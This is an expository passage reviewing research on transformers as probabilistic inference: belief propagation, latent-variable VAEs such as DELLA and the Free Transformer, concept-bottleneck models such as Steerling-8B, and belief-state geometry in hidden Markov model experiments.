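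This is nearly what an attention head does. If we factor $T$ into two smaller matrices, $T=UV^\top$, then $q_iU$ acts as the query and $q_jV$ as both the key and the value. The head probabilities are the attention weights. Several kinds of dependency, each with its own $T$, correspond to several attention heads.

The second term in the brackets, through which a word receives information from the words that have it as their head, has no counterpart in attention. Wu and Tu merge it with the first by assuming that $T$ is symmetric, which they say makes the head probabilities symmetric too. But the model normalises each word's probabilities separately. If "dogs" and "bark" also score 2, then "dogs" is the head of "old" with probability 0.88, but "old" is the head of "dogs" with probability 0.5. An attention layer therefore reproduces only part of the mean-field update, even with a symmetric $T$.

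The model also lacks a transformer's feedforward block, adds the original word scores at every iteration in place of a residual connection, and uses the same weights throughout. The advantage is that every coordinate of a word's vector has a defined meaning at every layer, as the probability or score of one label, although a person still has to work out what each label stands for.

Wu and Tu trained the model on datasets of roughly 10,000 to 60,000 sentences, usually with a fifth to a half as many parameters as the Transformer they compared it with. It labelled parts of speech in a standard news corpus with 96.3% accuracy, against the Transformer's 96.4%, and was slightly better at recognising names. It was worse at filling in masked words, with a perplexity (a measure of uncertainty, where lower is better) of 123 against 102 on the larger of two corpora. On larger datasets it did much worse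 than the Transformer, and Wu and Tu suspect this is because it has no feedforward block. The dependency arcs it inferred only partly matched human intuition. They also warn that the resemblance does not justify using their model to interpret ordinary Transformers, since forcing keys and values to share weights, as their model does, can make a Transformer worse.

### One layer as one round of belief propagation

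Coppola (2026), in *Transformers are Bayesian Networks*, makes a stronger claim about Transformers whose feedforward blocks use the sigmoid function, which converts log-odds into probabilities. With suitable weights, one layer of such a network performs exactly one round of belief propagation. Each token stands for one node of the graph and stores its own belief and the index numbers of its neighbours. Two attention heads look up the two neighbours by index and copy their beliefs into separate slots. The feedforward block then adds the evidence:

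$$\text{new belief}=\sigma\big(\operatorname{logit}(m_0)+\operatorname{logit}(m_1)\big),\qquad \operatorname{logit}(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Neighbours with beliefs of 0.8 and 0.4 have log-odds of 1.39 and −0.41, which sum to 0.98 and give a new belief of 0.73. Coppola proved that such weights exist and that, on a tree, the beliefs are exact after a number of rounds equal to the tree's diameter. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

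A second theorem states that a forward pass of any sigmoid Transformer, whatever its weights, is weighted belief propagation on a graph built from the network's own attention weights and feedforward parameters. Coppola calls the proof "definitional" and argues that the content lies in recognising that the two computations are the same. But the theorem gives researchers nothing to interpret. A network with random weights satisfies it as well as a trained one does, the graph changes with every sentence because the attention weights do, and the graph's nodes are token positions with no linguistic meaning attached.

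In the explicit construction, evidence needs as many layers to cross a parse tree as the tree's diameter. A balanced binary tree over 32 words has a diameter of 10 and so needs 10 layers, while a tree that splits off one word at a time has a diameter of 32 and needs 32. Coppola concludes that a chain of reasoning with $k$ hops requires $k$ layers.

That holds for messages that cross one link per layer, but attention can connect distant positions directly. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) proves that $\lfloor\log_2 k\rfloor+2$ layers are enough to follow $k$ pointers in a row when each position points to an earlier one. For 64 hops, that is 8 layers. Layers can do this by doubling the number of hops covered. Once every position has stored where two hops lead, it can look up the entry stored at that destination to find where four hops lead. *A Little Depth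 Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves a similar result for deciding whether two nodes of a graph are connected, which takes 38 layers for 1,000 nodes. If a network used doubling, its middle layers would hold shortcuts between distant positions rather than belief-propagation messages.

Coppola also trained a small two-layer network on 18,000 random graphs. On new graphs, its probabilities were off by less than 0.001 on average. But each graph had only two variables, so one round of belief propagation was enough, and the experiment could not show whether evidence advances one link per layer. The network also used ReLU, a different nonlinear function, and Coppola notes that its internal quantities may differ from those of belief propagation even though its outputs match.

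Other theorists have fitted different models to the same architecture. *Neural expectation-maximization and meta-models* (2026) proposes that a bidirectional Transformer encoder implicitly works on a graph that links the latent variables of all tokens to one another and to a common root cause. *Transformers as Unrolled Inference in Probabilistic Laplacian Eigenmaps* (2025) derives a block from optimisation steps on a variational objective and analyses the network before training. Because several models resemble the architecture, a formal resemblance cannot identify which algorithm a given network runs, if it runs any of them.

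### One layer per level of a grammar

In *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars*, Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues (2026) construct a Transformer in which each layer corresponds to one level of a parse tree. Their grammars have a fixed number of levels, $d$, and no phrase can contain another phrase of its own type.

For a grammar with $d$ levels, the network has $d$ blocks. In each block, an attention head gathers the parts of a phrase, and the feedforward part looks up the phrase type that produces them. It writes the answer to a new coordinate, and the residual connection preserves the lower levels. After three blocks, the vector holds the words and three levels of phrases in separate coordinates. Another $5d+7$ feedforward layers then work back down the tree to find which words could come next. For a grammar with five levels, the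 network has 5 blocks and 32 further layers.

The latent variables in this network would be easy to read, but the construction requires a very large network. Its attention depends only on position, so each possible tree shape needs its own head in every block, and binary trees over ten words alone have 4,862 shapes. Nandakumar and colleagues acknowledge that the size estimate is not tight for realistic collections of parsed sentences. The theorem also guarantees only that the network gives almost no probability to impossible next words, not that it ranks the possible ones correctly, so the network parses without weighing one parse against another.

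Like Coppola's explicit weights, this is an existence proof. Trained networks can come close to such solutions on artificial data. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) reports that the layers of Transformers trained on tree-structured sequences linearly predict the expected belief-propagation messages.

### Layers that act on earlier findings

A network may not need all the layers it has, even if it has enough to run a given algorithm. Raj and Reddy (2026), in *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, worked out when depth improves inference and then tested the answer in trained networks. They studied in-context learning, in which a model adapts to examples in its input without changing its weights. Each input contains pairs $(x_i,y_i)$ generated by $y=\theta\cdot x+\text{noise}$, and the network has to predict $y$ for a new $x$. The latent context variable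 is the vector $\theta$, which is the same for all pairs in one input but differs between inputs.

The examples communicate only through averages. At layer $\ell+1$, each example $z_i=(x_i,y_i)$ contributes a few numbers, and the layer pools them:

$$\varphi_{\ell+1}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_{\ell+1}(z_i,\Phi_\ell),\qquad \Phi_{\ell+1}=(\Phi_\ell,\varphi_{\ell+1}).$$

$\Phi_\ell$ is the list of all statistics pooled so far, and the function $\lambda_{\ell+1}$ determines what the next layer measures. If each of $L$ layers pools $d$ numbers, the total is $M=dL$. Raj and Reddy hold $M$ fixed so that a deep network cannot do better simply by collecting more information. Its only advantage is that $\lambda_{\ell+1}$ can depend on $\Phi_\ell$, so later measurements can depend on earlier results. A one-layer network has to fix all $M$ measurements in advance.

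This advantage disappears if $\theta$ follows a Gaussian distribution. If a coordinate of $\theta$ has variance 1 and is measured with noise of variance 0.01, the remaining variance is 0.0099 whether the reading was 0.2 or 2. The values of the readings change the estimate of $\theta$ but not which directions are still uncertain, so there is no reason to revise the plan. The best plan is to measure the $M$ directions in which $\theta$ varies most, and one layer can do that.

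Raj and Reddy built a tree-shaped prior to make depth useful. Each $\theta$ corresponds to a path from the root of a binary tree to a leaf, and each branching point has its own coordinate. With eight levels there are 255 coordinates and 256 possible paths, but only the eight coordinates on the chosen path are nonzero, and the sign of each gives the next turn. An adaptive strategy measures the root coordinate, follows its sign to the next branching point, measures the coordinate there, and so on.

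A single layer can also take one measurement per level by combining all the coordinates on that level, but the combined signal is weaker relative to the noise. With the paper's settings, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the fourth turn produces a signal of 0.25 if the layer measures the right coordinate but only 0.09 if it measures all eight combined. The combined measurements stop being useful after about three levels, and the adaptive ones after five or six. The theory therefore predicts that depth starts to help at a budget of about three measurements.

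The trained networks mostly confirmed this. With the Gaussian prior, deep and one-layer networks had about the same error. With the tree prior, the one-layer network with feedforward blocks matched the best fixed plan that Raj and Reddy could find. The deep network beat that plan but did worse than the adaptive strategy, and neither more examples nor larger feedforward blocks closed the gap.

Raj and Reddy tested by intervention whether later layers use the results of earlier ones, which lower error alone does not prove. They used an eight-layer network in which the keys determine what each layer measures. They recorded the keys during a run on one path and inserted them into a run on another, from a chosen layer onwards. If the keys were the same for every input, this would change nothing. The error rose sharply when the two paths parted near the root and the insertion began in an early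 layer, but barely changed when the paths were close together or the insertion began in a late layer. This is strong evidence that the network uses partial information about $\theta$ to select its next measurement.

These networks used linear attention, which has no softmax, so each head pools one number that is the same for every new $x$. In the main experiments, the architecture also kept the examples separate from the accumulated statistics. Raj and Reddy repeated the tree experiment with conventional linear attention and with softmax attention, and depth helped in both. They repeated the key test only with linear attention. A softmax head can retrieve a different summary for each new $x$, so a fixed number of heads limits communication less strictly with softmax attention.

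The result is mixed for interpretability. The network's estimate of the latent variable goes from coarse to fine across layers, as the inference view predicts. But under the adaptive strategy, the fifth number means "turn left or right" at whichever branching point the first four have reached, so a probe that reads only the fifth number recovers the turn but not the branching point. The setting is also simpler than text, because the order of the examples does not matter and $\theta$ never changes within an input. In a hidden Markov model, the network would also have to carry its posterior forward as the state changes. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) treats this as a separate ability from accumulating evidence.

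### Attention weights as probabilities

A more local account finds the latent variable inside a single attention head. Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, supposes that each position $i$ has a hidden source $J_i$, the position that holds the information it needs. If the source is $j$, the query $q_i$ is a noisy copy of the key $k_j$, with Gaussian noise of variance $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of the key vector. Bayes' rule then gives

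$$P(J_i=j\mid q_i,K)\propto \pi_j\exp\left(\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}-\frac{\lVert k_j\rVert^2}{2\sqrt{d_k}}\right),$$

where $K$ is the set of keys and $\pi_j$ is the prior probability of source $j$. Without $\pi_j$ and the last term, this is the usual formula for attention weights. The two cancel if all keys have the same length and all sources are equally likely beforehand, or if longer keys have higher priors in just the right proportion. With $d_k=64$, a key whose squared length is greater by 16 has to be 2.7 times as likely beforehand.

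Such a prior always exists, so one can read any set of attention weights as posterior probabilities. *Attention as In-Context Empirical Bayes* (2026) similarly reads the output of attention as an average of a few possible values, weighted by their probabilities given a noisy observation. Reading the weights as posterior probabilities is testable only if an experimenter can independently identify the source, such as the noun that a pronoun refers to. Even then, as Chedid points out, a large weight need not mean a large influence. Moving weight between two sources with the same value vector does not change the output.

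A network can also compute probabilities without expressing them as attention weights. In *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026), attention depended only on position and weighted the two input tokens about equally. The token embeddings supplied the evidence about the hidden cause, and attention averaged it. Anyone who read the attention weights as beliefs about the cause would wrongly conclude that the network never updated those beliefs.

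### Predictions that could turn out false

The mean-field account predicts that a latent variable is encoded the same way at every layer, because the Probabilistic Transformer repeats one update with one set of weights. If an ordinary Transformer worked this way, a probe trained to find verbs at layer 10 should also work at layer 60. But an ordinary Transformer has separate weights at each layer, so it is far from certain that the probe would transfer.

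Coppola's theorem about arbitrary weights is compatible with any observation, but the explicit construction rules some out. It predicts attention heads that select a token by matching a single index, and feedforward blocks that add log-odds. Coppola also proved that a sigmoid network with exactly correct beliefs on these graphs must give both neighbours a weight of 1 and add no bias, so different weights in such a network would refute the account. Current language models generally do not use sigmoid feedforward blocks, and for them the account predicts only that something similar should appear.

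If evidence crosses one hop per layer, problems with more steps should also depend on deeper layers. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) tested this in pretrained language models by intervening on their layers, and found that more complex problems did not shift the computation deeper. Many layers in the second half only adjusted the final probabilities, without computing anything that later layers used. This is evidence against one hop per layer in those models, but weaker evidence against doubling, in which going from four hops to eight takes only one more layer.

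Gupta and colleagues found one case where depth varied with the task. When a model recalled a fact whose answer spanned several tokens, the first token needed more layers than the rest. Treating layers as steps of inference can explain this, since the first token settles most of the uncertainty about the answer. A simpler possible explanation is that later tokens are easier to guess once the first is known. The two explanations differ only if the middle layers hold probabilities over competing answers.

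## Transformers trained with latent variables built in

Instead of working out which algorithm a finished Transformer runs, a designer can give the network latent variables from the start and choose a training objective that rewards using them. Most attempts build on the variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling introduced in 2013. Its encoder reads a whole text $x$ and outputs a probability distribution $q(z\mid x)$ over a latent variable $z$. Its decoder reconstructs the text from a value drawn from that distribution. To write new text, one draws $z$ from a fixed prior $p(z)$, usually a standard normal distribution, and runs only the decoder. Training maximises

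$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}[\log p(x\mid z)]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the encoder's distribution from the prior, and it limits how much information $z$ can carry about the text. Without this term, the encoder could copy the whole text into $z$, and the decoder would produce nonsense from a $z$ drawn from the prior.

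### Why decoders ignore their latent variables

A strong decoder can make the latent variable useless. *The Free Transformer* (Fleuret, 2025) considers a hidden coin flip that decides which symbol dominates a sequence. Suppose the coin is fair, the sequence has 20 symbols, each 0 or 1, and each symbol matches the coin with probability 0.9. Without the latent variable $z$, a decoder that predicts every symbol without looking at the others needs 20 bits for the sequence. If $z$ holds the result of the flip, the decoder needs 0.47 bits per symbol, or 9.4 bits in all, and the divergence adds 1 bit, for a total of 10.4.

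A Transformer decoder can usually infer the coin's outcome from the first few symbols. Without $z$, it needs 10.4 bits, because uncertainty about the coin adds one bit spread over those symbols. With $z$, the total is also 10.4 bits, so using $z$ doesn't improve the objective. Early in training, when $z$ is mostly noise, ignoring it gives a better score. The encoder's distribution then falls back to the prior, the divergence goes to zero, and the decoder becomes an ordinary language model. This is called posterior collapse.

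Altabaa and Lafferty (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, prove a general version. Let $x$ be a prompt and $y$ the response, and multiply the divergence by a weight $\beta$. The loss is then

$$H(y\mid x)-(1-\beta)\,I(y;z\mid x)+\text{mismatch},$$

where $H$ is the unavoidable uncertainty about the response, $I$ is the information that $z$ adds about it, and the mismatch measures how far the decoder and the prior are from what the encoder implies. The standard objective has $\beta=1$, so the information term vanishes. A smaller $\beta$ rewards information, but it rewards any information, including the choice of wording or punctuation.

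Hu, Yi and colleagues review the usual remedies in *Fuse It More Deeply!*. Weakening the decoder makes $z$ necessary but also makes the language model worse. Annealing gradually raises the weight on the divergence from zero, but the schedule is hard to tune. Free bits ignores the divergence up to a threshold, so $z$ can carry a little information without penalty, but the objective becomes less smooth. Some researchers have instead trained the encoder more than the decoder. Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) go further in *Latent Thought Models with Variational Bayes Inference-Time Computation* by fitting a separate posterior to each text in a fast optimisation, while the weights shared by all texts change slowly.

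OPTIMUS (2020) was the first large attempt to combine a VAE with pretrained Transformers. It used BERT as the encoder and GPT-2 as the decoder, with annealing and free bits to prevent collapse. One vector represented the whole text, so there was no need to track a variable across positions. But with a standard normal prior, the vector's coordinates have the same rotation problem as in factor analysis, and the model defines no relations between them.

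### A latent variable at every layer

OPTIMUS fed its latent vector to GPT-2 in two ways, by adding it to every token embedding and by supplying it as an extra memory token that each layer could attend to. Other models added the vector to the final layer's output. Hu and colleagues argue that the signal fades with depth when the vector is added to the embeddings, that attention can give a memory token little or no weight, and that a vector added to the final layer's output comes too late to influence the layers' computation.

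They also object that adding $z$ to the embeddings creates noise in the attention scores. If $\langle a,b\rangle$ is the score between a query made from $a$ and a key made from $b$, the new score between tokens $i$ and $j$ is

$$\langle e_i,e_j\rangle+\langle e_i,z\rangle+\langle z,e_j\rangle+\langle z,z\rangle,$$

and the last term is the supposed noise. This objection is weak. Attention normalises the scores over $j$, so the last term, which is the same for every $j$, cancels out.

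Their own model, DELLA (2022), has one latent vector $z_\ell$ for each layer. The encoder infers each vector from those of the layers below and from its own representation of the text at layer $\ell$. The decoder then multiplies it into attention's value vectors $v_i$:

$$\tilde v_i=(A_\ell v_i)\circ(B_\ell z_\ell).$$

Here $\circ$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate, and $A_\ell$ and $B_\ell$ are each a sum of a few learned matrices. Hu and colleagues call this a low-rank tensor product. If a coordinate of $B_\ell z_\ell$ is 2, that coordinate of the value vectors doubles at every position, and if it is 0, that coordinate becomes 0. As written, the formula has no constant term in the multiplier, so the decoder can't ignore $z_\ell$ by setting the multiplier to 1. That probably explains much of DELLA's resistance to collapse.

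For ordinary text generation, Hu and colleagues built DELLA on the 12-layer version of GPT-2, with 32 numbers in each latent vector, and compared it with the three older designs in the same pretrained model. On Yelp reviews, the divergence was 29.5 for DELLA, 4.8 to 7.5 for the older designs and 15.1 for OPTIMUS. In DELLA, 23 latent coordinates responded to the text, compared with at most 13 otherwise. All the VAEs trained with an annealing schedule, so the comparison doesn't show how DELLA performs without one. Text quality improved less consistently. DELLA scored 57.2 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human text, and the memory-token design scored 57.4. By two other measures, the distribution of DELLA's texts was closer to that of human texts.

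DELLA's estimated perplexity was 12.4, compared with about 20 for the older designs and 22.1 for GPT-2 without latent variables. This gain looks too large. DELLA's reconstruction loss was 111 lower than the memory-token design's, while its divergence was only 24 higher in the same units. If a decoder already predicts about as well as possible, extra information can't lower the reconstruction loss by more than it raises the divergence. Either the baselines predicted far worse than they could have, or the figures are not quite comparable.

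These measures show only how much information the latent vectors carry, not whether a person could interpret them. Hu and colleagues also prove a bound suggesting that training entangles the vectors of different layers. They consider this an advantage because it stops information from fading, but it would work against giving each layer a separate meaning, such as syntax in layer 3 and topic in layer 9.

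### Latent variables reached through attention

Attention can also free a latent variable from any one position. The model in *Disentangling semantics in language through VAEs and a certain architectural choice* (2020) has a fixed number of latent variables, however long the sentence is. Its encoder has one learned query vector for each variable, and each query attends to the words of the sentence and gathers the information for its variable. In "The dog chased a ball", one query could learn to attend to the subject, "dog", and another to the object, "ball". Both could still find those words if an adverb at the start moved every word one place to the right.

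Felhi, Le Roux and Seddah developed this into the Attention-Driven VAE, or ADVAE, in 2022. They wanted each latent variable to hold the content of one syntactic role, such as the subject or the object, without giving the model any syntactic labels. To test this, they checked which role each variable attended to most in the encoder, then changed one variable and checked which role changed in the decoder's output. On short English sentences from SNLI, a dataset based on image captions, ADVAE separated the roles better than ordinary sequence VAEs and Transformer VAEs did. The decoder test is more convincing because it involves an intervention. However, caption sentences are unusually uniform, and the subject is nearly always near the beginning.

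The same three researchers built QKVAE to separate syntax from meaning. Its decoder also reads latent variables through attention, but one variable produces the keys and another produces the values. This pushes word order and sentence form towards the key variable, which controls the attention weights, and content towards the value variable. They tested it by combining the syntax variable of one sentence with the meaning variable of another. QKVAE transferred syntax about as well as models trained with supervision, and comparable supervised models needed more than 50,000 labelled examples to beat it on both syntax and meaning. This is good evidence that architecture can supply some of the assumptions that unlabelled data lack. The separation is coarse, though, because the components within the syntax and meaning variables have no labels of their own.

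A fixed number of variables is a poor fit for texts of very different lengths. Henderson and Fehr's Nonparametric Variational Information Bottleneck (2023) lets the number vary. It treats the vectors available to attention as a weighted mixture distribution, and its prior is a Dirichlet process, a probability distribution over mixtures with no fixed limit on the number of components. The penalty for diverging from this prior can reduce a vector's weight to zero, which makes the vector unavailable to attention, and also limits the information in the remaining vectors. A 30-character sentence, for example, might end up with eight usable vectors.

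Also in 2023, Behjati, Fehr and Henderson applied this bottleneck to stacked self-attention layers in a character-level Transformer encoder. They found that the layers corresponded to increasing levels of abstraction, and that the compressed representations held more linguistic information and were more robust to corrupted input. Of the designs so far, this one comes closest to giving depth a stated meaning, with later layers representing larger units. But the model has no explicit links between vectors at one layer and the vectors they continue from the layer below, and the surviving vectors are unlabeled.

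### Random bits in the middle of a decoder

ADVAE, QKVAE and the character model were small by current standards, and DELLA's GPT-2 had only 12 layers. Fleuret tested a built-in latent variable in much larger networks with the Free Transformer, a standard decoder that receives 16 bits per token halfway up the stack. The bits select one of 65,536 learned vectors, which the next layer adds to the input for its keys and values. An encoder chooses bits that suit the text during training, and the bits are uniformly random during generation.

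The encoder reuses the first half of the decoder and adds a single layer that can look in both directions. That layer uses the same learned query at every position, which Fleuret chose so that it would capture properties of the whole sequence instead of translating each token into a code. To prevent collapse, Fleuret uses free bits with a threshold $\kappa$ at each token, so the penalty is

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max\big(0,\ \mathrm{KL}_t-\kappa\big).$$

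A toy experiment shows how $\kappa$ determines what the latent variable holds. Each sequence had 64 underscores, with a block of eight identical letters at a random place and occasional exclamation marks as noise. The prompt gave the letter. Fleuret generated several sequences from the same random bits to see what they had in common. With $\kappa$ at 1/64 of a bit per token, they had nothing in common. At 1/8 of a bit, the block appeared in about the same place each time, and at 1 bit, the noise stayed nearly fixed as well. At 8 bits, the encoder put the whole sequence into the latent variable, and generation from random bits failed.

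The number of bits each fact takes explains this order. The block has 57 possible starting places, so its position takes 5.8 bits, while the noise takes about 22. The four thresholds allow roughly 1, 8, 64 and 512 bits per sequence. Position is the useful fact that takes the fewest bits, so the latent variable stores it first. The variable came to represent position because a limit of roughly 8 bits has room for the position but not the noise, and a different $\kappa$ gave it a different meaning.

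Fleuret trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 28 layers on 47 billion tokens, and one with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers on up to a trillion tokens. The baselines were the same networks without latent variables, and both versions used training settings tuned for the baselines. After a trillion tokens, with the latent variables allowed half a bit per token, the larger model scored 62.3% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 59.2% for its baseline. On a programming test it scored 29.9%, compared with 26.8%. It did slightly worse than the baseline on several other tests, including one of easy science questions, where it scored 71.1% compared with 72.1%. The extra layer added about 3% to the computation. Allowing 4 bits per token ruined performance, which makes sense because the baseline needed only 2.6 bits to predict a token, so 4 bits were enough to copy the text.

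The encoder also runs on the prompt at test time, so some of the gain could come from reading the prompt in both directions rather than from decisions the model makes while writing. The benchmarks measure performance and don't test what the bits mean. At half a bit per token, the latent variables can carry 500 bits over a 1,000-token text, and no one has linked those bits to topics or plans.

The design also does not specify any relations between the bits, which are independent under the prior. Fleuret points out that a network can turn independent noise into latent variables with any pattern of dependence, by computing each one from the noise, the text and the earlier variables. But the structure then exists only in the network's ordinary activations, where it is as hard to find as in any other Transformer.

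### Adding latent variables to a trained model

Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so some researchers add latent variables to an existing one. *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (2026) trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters from scratch and also extended Llama-3.1-8B by further pretraining. Both approaches used a small two-layer Transformer that works on blocks of four tokens. The "concepts" are unnamed entries in a learned code.

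Altabaa and Lafferty aimed more specifically to find the strategies a language model uses to solve problems. To add 3, 7, 2 and 8, for example, a model can go from left to right or add in pairs. Both methods begin with 3 + 7 = 10 but differ at the next step, where the model writes either 10 + 2 or 2 + 8. Altabaa and Lafferty split a model into a router, which reads the problem and draws a latent vector $z$, and a generator, which writes the solution with $z$ inserted as an extra token. An encoder that receives the finished solution helps during training.

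Posterior collapse is especially severe here because the generator starts as a copy of a model that already produces the right mixture of solutions without $z$, so the standard objective is at its optimum before training begins. Altabaa and Lafferty divided the reconstruction term by the original model's average loss, so that it measures the fraction of the remaining uncertainty that $z$ removes. They also gave more weight to tokens to which the original model assigned lower probability. In the sum above, the token that begins the second step gets a large weight, while the digits of an answer that is already determined get almost none.

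They used versions of the open model Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and six kinds of problem, including sorting, finding a path through a grid and converting numbers to another base. Each kind had three known strategies, which the training data did not label. They tested whether reusing a $z$ drawn for one problem on another of the same kind produced the same strategy. If $z$ had no effect and the strategies were equally common, the two solutions would use the same strategy a third of the time. Linear probes could already decode the strategy from the original model's activations. The standard and new objectives both preserved valid solutions, but the standard one left $z$ unused or unrelated to strategy, while the new one aligned $z$ with strategy. When the weights favoured unsurprising tokens instead, the alignment was weaker, which supports the explanation that strategy choices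 occur at surprising tokens.

The meaning of the recovered variable still depended on the kind of problem. The same region of the latent space could correspond to "merge sort" in one kind and "right to left" in another, and a linear classifier could separate the strategies only when given the kind of problem. Altabaa and Lafferty had also trained the original models on a known set of strategies. They leave open whether the method works for open-ended reasoning, where no such set is known and a strategy may not be clearly defined.

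### Concepts with names fixed in advance

In all these designs, a person has to find out afterwards what a variable means, or at best knows its general role. A concept-bottleneck model has a named variable for each concept on a list, and learns these variables from labelled data. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained one with 8 billion parameters, Steerling-8B, on 1.35 trillion tokens. It is a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens in blocks instead of always writing the next one.

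The labels came from an automated pipeline that extracted more than 33,000 concepts from documents and marked which ones appeared in each chunk of the training text. Madsen and colleagues had human raters score how well each concept name in a sample fitted a set of typical words. The pipeline's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by people and 2.72 or less for names of related but wrong concepts.

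The concepts enter after the last Transformer layer. For each token, the network computes an activation $k_i$ between 0 and 1 for every named concept and $u_j$ for every one of about 100,000 unnamed ones. Each concept has its own learned vector, $K_i$ or $U_j$, and the model splits its final vector $h$ into three parts:

$$h=\sum_i k_iK_i+\sum_j u_jU_j+\varepsilon.$$

The residual $\varepsilon$ is the part that the concepts don't account for. Because the output layer is linear, each token's score splits in the same way. If the score for "goal" is 6, for example, 3 might come from the concept football, 2 from unnamed concepts and 1 from the residual.

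This gives the variables at the top of the network names, but it doesn't explain the layers below. Madsen and colleagues say plainly that they make no claim about every neuron or attention head. The location of a concept among the tokens is also uncertain, because the labels apply to whole chunks. During training, the model combines its activations into the probability that the concept appears at least once:

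$$1-\prod_t(1-k_{i,t}).$$

A chunk of 100 tokens gets a probability of 0.87 if every token has an activation of 0.02, or if one token has 0.87 and the rest each have zero. The concept loss is the same in both cases, so only the word-prediction loss can favor placing the concept at a sensible token.

Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the concept module, over about three orders of magnitude of computation. They report that the module made performance slightly worse, by an amount that did not grow with scale. All four of their interpretability measures improved with scale, in both diffusion models and ordinary next-token models. For one measure, a language model judged whether the tokens that a concept promotes match its name, and Steerling-8B scored 3.77 out of 5. On standard benchmarks, Steerling-8B came within roughly 10% of the average of similar-sized open models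 trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Those models also differed in data and design, so the paired small models are better evidence of how the module affects performance.

An early test of control went less well. On a late checkpoint from the main training run, Madsen and colleagues added a concept's vector to the hidden states and had a language model rate the resulting text from 0 to 2. Adding the vector made the concept more evident than asking for it in the prompt did (1.07 compared with 0.91), but text quality was lower (0.97 compared with 1.59). About a third of the concepts did not become active at any injection strength. The researchers attributed this to the model not having been trained with injected concepts, and added a phase of such training to the next stage.

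### How information can bypass the names

The decomposition of the score would be exact even if the concept vectors were random, because $\varepsilon$ is defined as whatever remains after the other two parts are subtracted from $h$. How much of the prediction depends on each part is therefore more important. Madsen and colleagues randomly drop the residual during training to discourage the model from relying on it, and they report that the share of the score that comes from concepts was 0.876 for Steerling-8B.

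That share includes the unnamed concepts. If named concepts contributed 1 to a score, unnamed ones 6 and the residual 1, the concept share would be 0.875, even though named concepts contributed only an eighth of the score. In the smaller models, up to 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts could be active at a token in the final phase of training. The high share therefore shows that the residual contributes little, but a person may still be unable to read most of the prediction.

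To keep unnamed concepts from duplicating the named ones, Madsen and colleagues penalise the covariance between the two parts. They argue that a linear measure is appropriate because the output layer adds the parts linearly. However, concepts can still be duplicated when the covariance is zero. For example, if a named activation is equally often 0, 0.5 and 1, an unnamed concept that is active only at 0.5 has zero covariance with the named activation but is completely determined by it. Even the linear measure got worse in the final third of the main training run, which Madsen and colleagues attribute to heavy masking of the input combined with less use of the correct labels.

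A named concept can also carry information that its name doesn't describe, a problem known as concept leakage. An activation can take any value between 0 and 1, so the network could use small differences in "sports" to record something else, such as gender in Madsen and colleagues' example. The calculated effect of the concept on the output would still be correct, but its name would be incomplete. To guard against this, they replace the predicted activations with the correct labels during part of training, so that the output layer can't rely on anything hidden in them. In the main run, they did this for every token at first and then for about half, so the remaining predictions could still carry extra information.

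The most direct remedy would be to remove the residual and force everything through the concepts. Madsen and colleagues tried this in a smaller model, but kept the residual because the model lost too much capability without it. The unnamed concepts would still have remained. If those were removed too, the model could use only what its list of 33,000 concepts can express.

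## Experiments on sequences with known hidden states

Steerling-8B's concept labels may contain errors, but an experimenter who generates the training text with a hidden Markov model knows the true state at every token. The experimenter can also use the hidden Markov model to calculate the probability of each state given only the tokens, and compare these probabilities with the activations of a Transformer trained on the tokens alone.

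### Updating a belief by hand

A belief state is the ideal reader's probability distribution over the hidden states. To show how it changes, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, use a small process called Zero-One-Random. It cycles through three hidden states in order, emitting 0 in $S_0$, 1 in $S_1$, and either bit with probability 1/2 in $S_R$. A reader who joins mid-sequence doesn't know which state comes next.

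For each token $x$, let $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ be the probability that the process, when in state $i$, emits $x$ and moves to state $j$. If the row vector $\eta$ is the current belief, Bayes' rule gives the belief after $x$ as

$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}.$$

Here $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones, so the denominator is the probability that the reader had given to $x$. Suppose the reader starts with equal probabilities for $S_0$, $S_1$ and $S_R$, and the first token is 1:

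$$\left(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13\right)T^{(1)}=\left(\tfrac16,0,\tfrac13\right)\ \longrightarrow\ \left(\tfrac13,0,\tfrac23\right).$$

The 1 came either from $S_1$, which always emits it and leads to $S_R$, or from $S_R$, which emits it half the time and leads to $S_0$. Now the reader sees a second 1:

$$\left(\tfrac13,0,\tfrac23\right)T^{(1)}=\left(\tfrac13,0,0\right)\ \longrightarrow\ (1,0,0).$$

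$S_0$ can't emit a 1, so the process must have been in $S_R$ and is now in $S_0$. The reader knows the state with certainty from then on.

A belief state can contain more than a prediction of the next token. For example, the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1 before any token has been seen, after "01" and after "10". But the probability that the following token is 1 is 1/2 before any token has been seen, 0 after "01" and 3/4 after "10".

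### A fractal in the residual stream

Shai, Marzen and colleagues ran their main experiment on a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and the tokens A, B and C. At each step, the process stays in its state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then emits the new state's own token with probability 0.85 and each of the other two with probability 0.075. A single token isn't enough to identify the state with certainty. If the three states are equally likely at first, observing an A changes their probabilities to 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075, and observing a B next changes them to about 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05.

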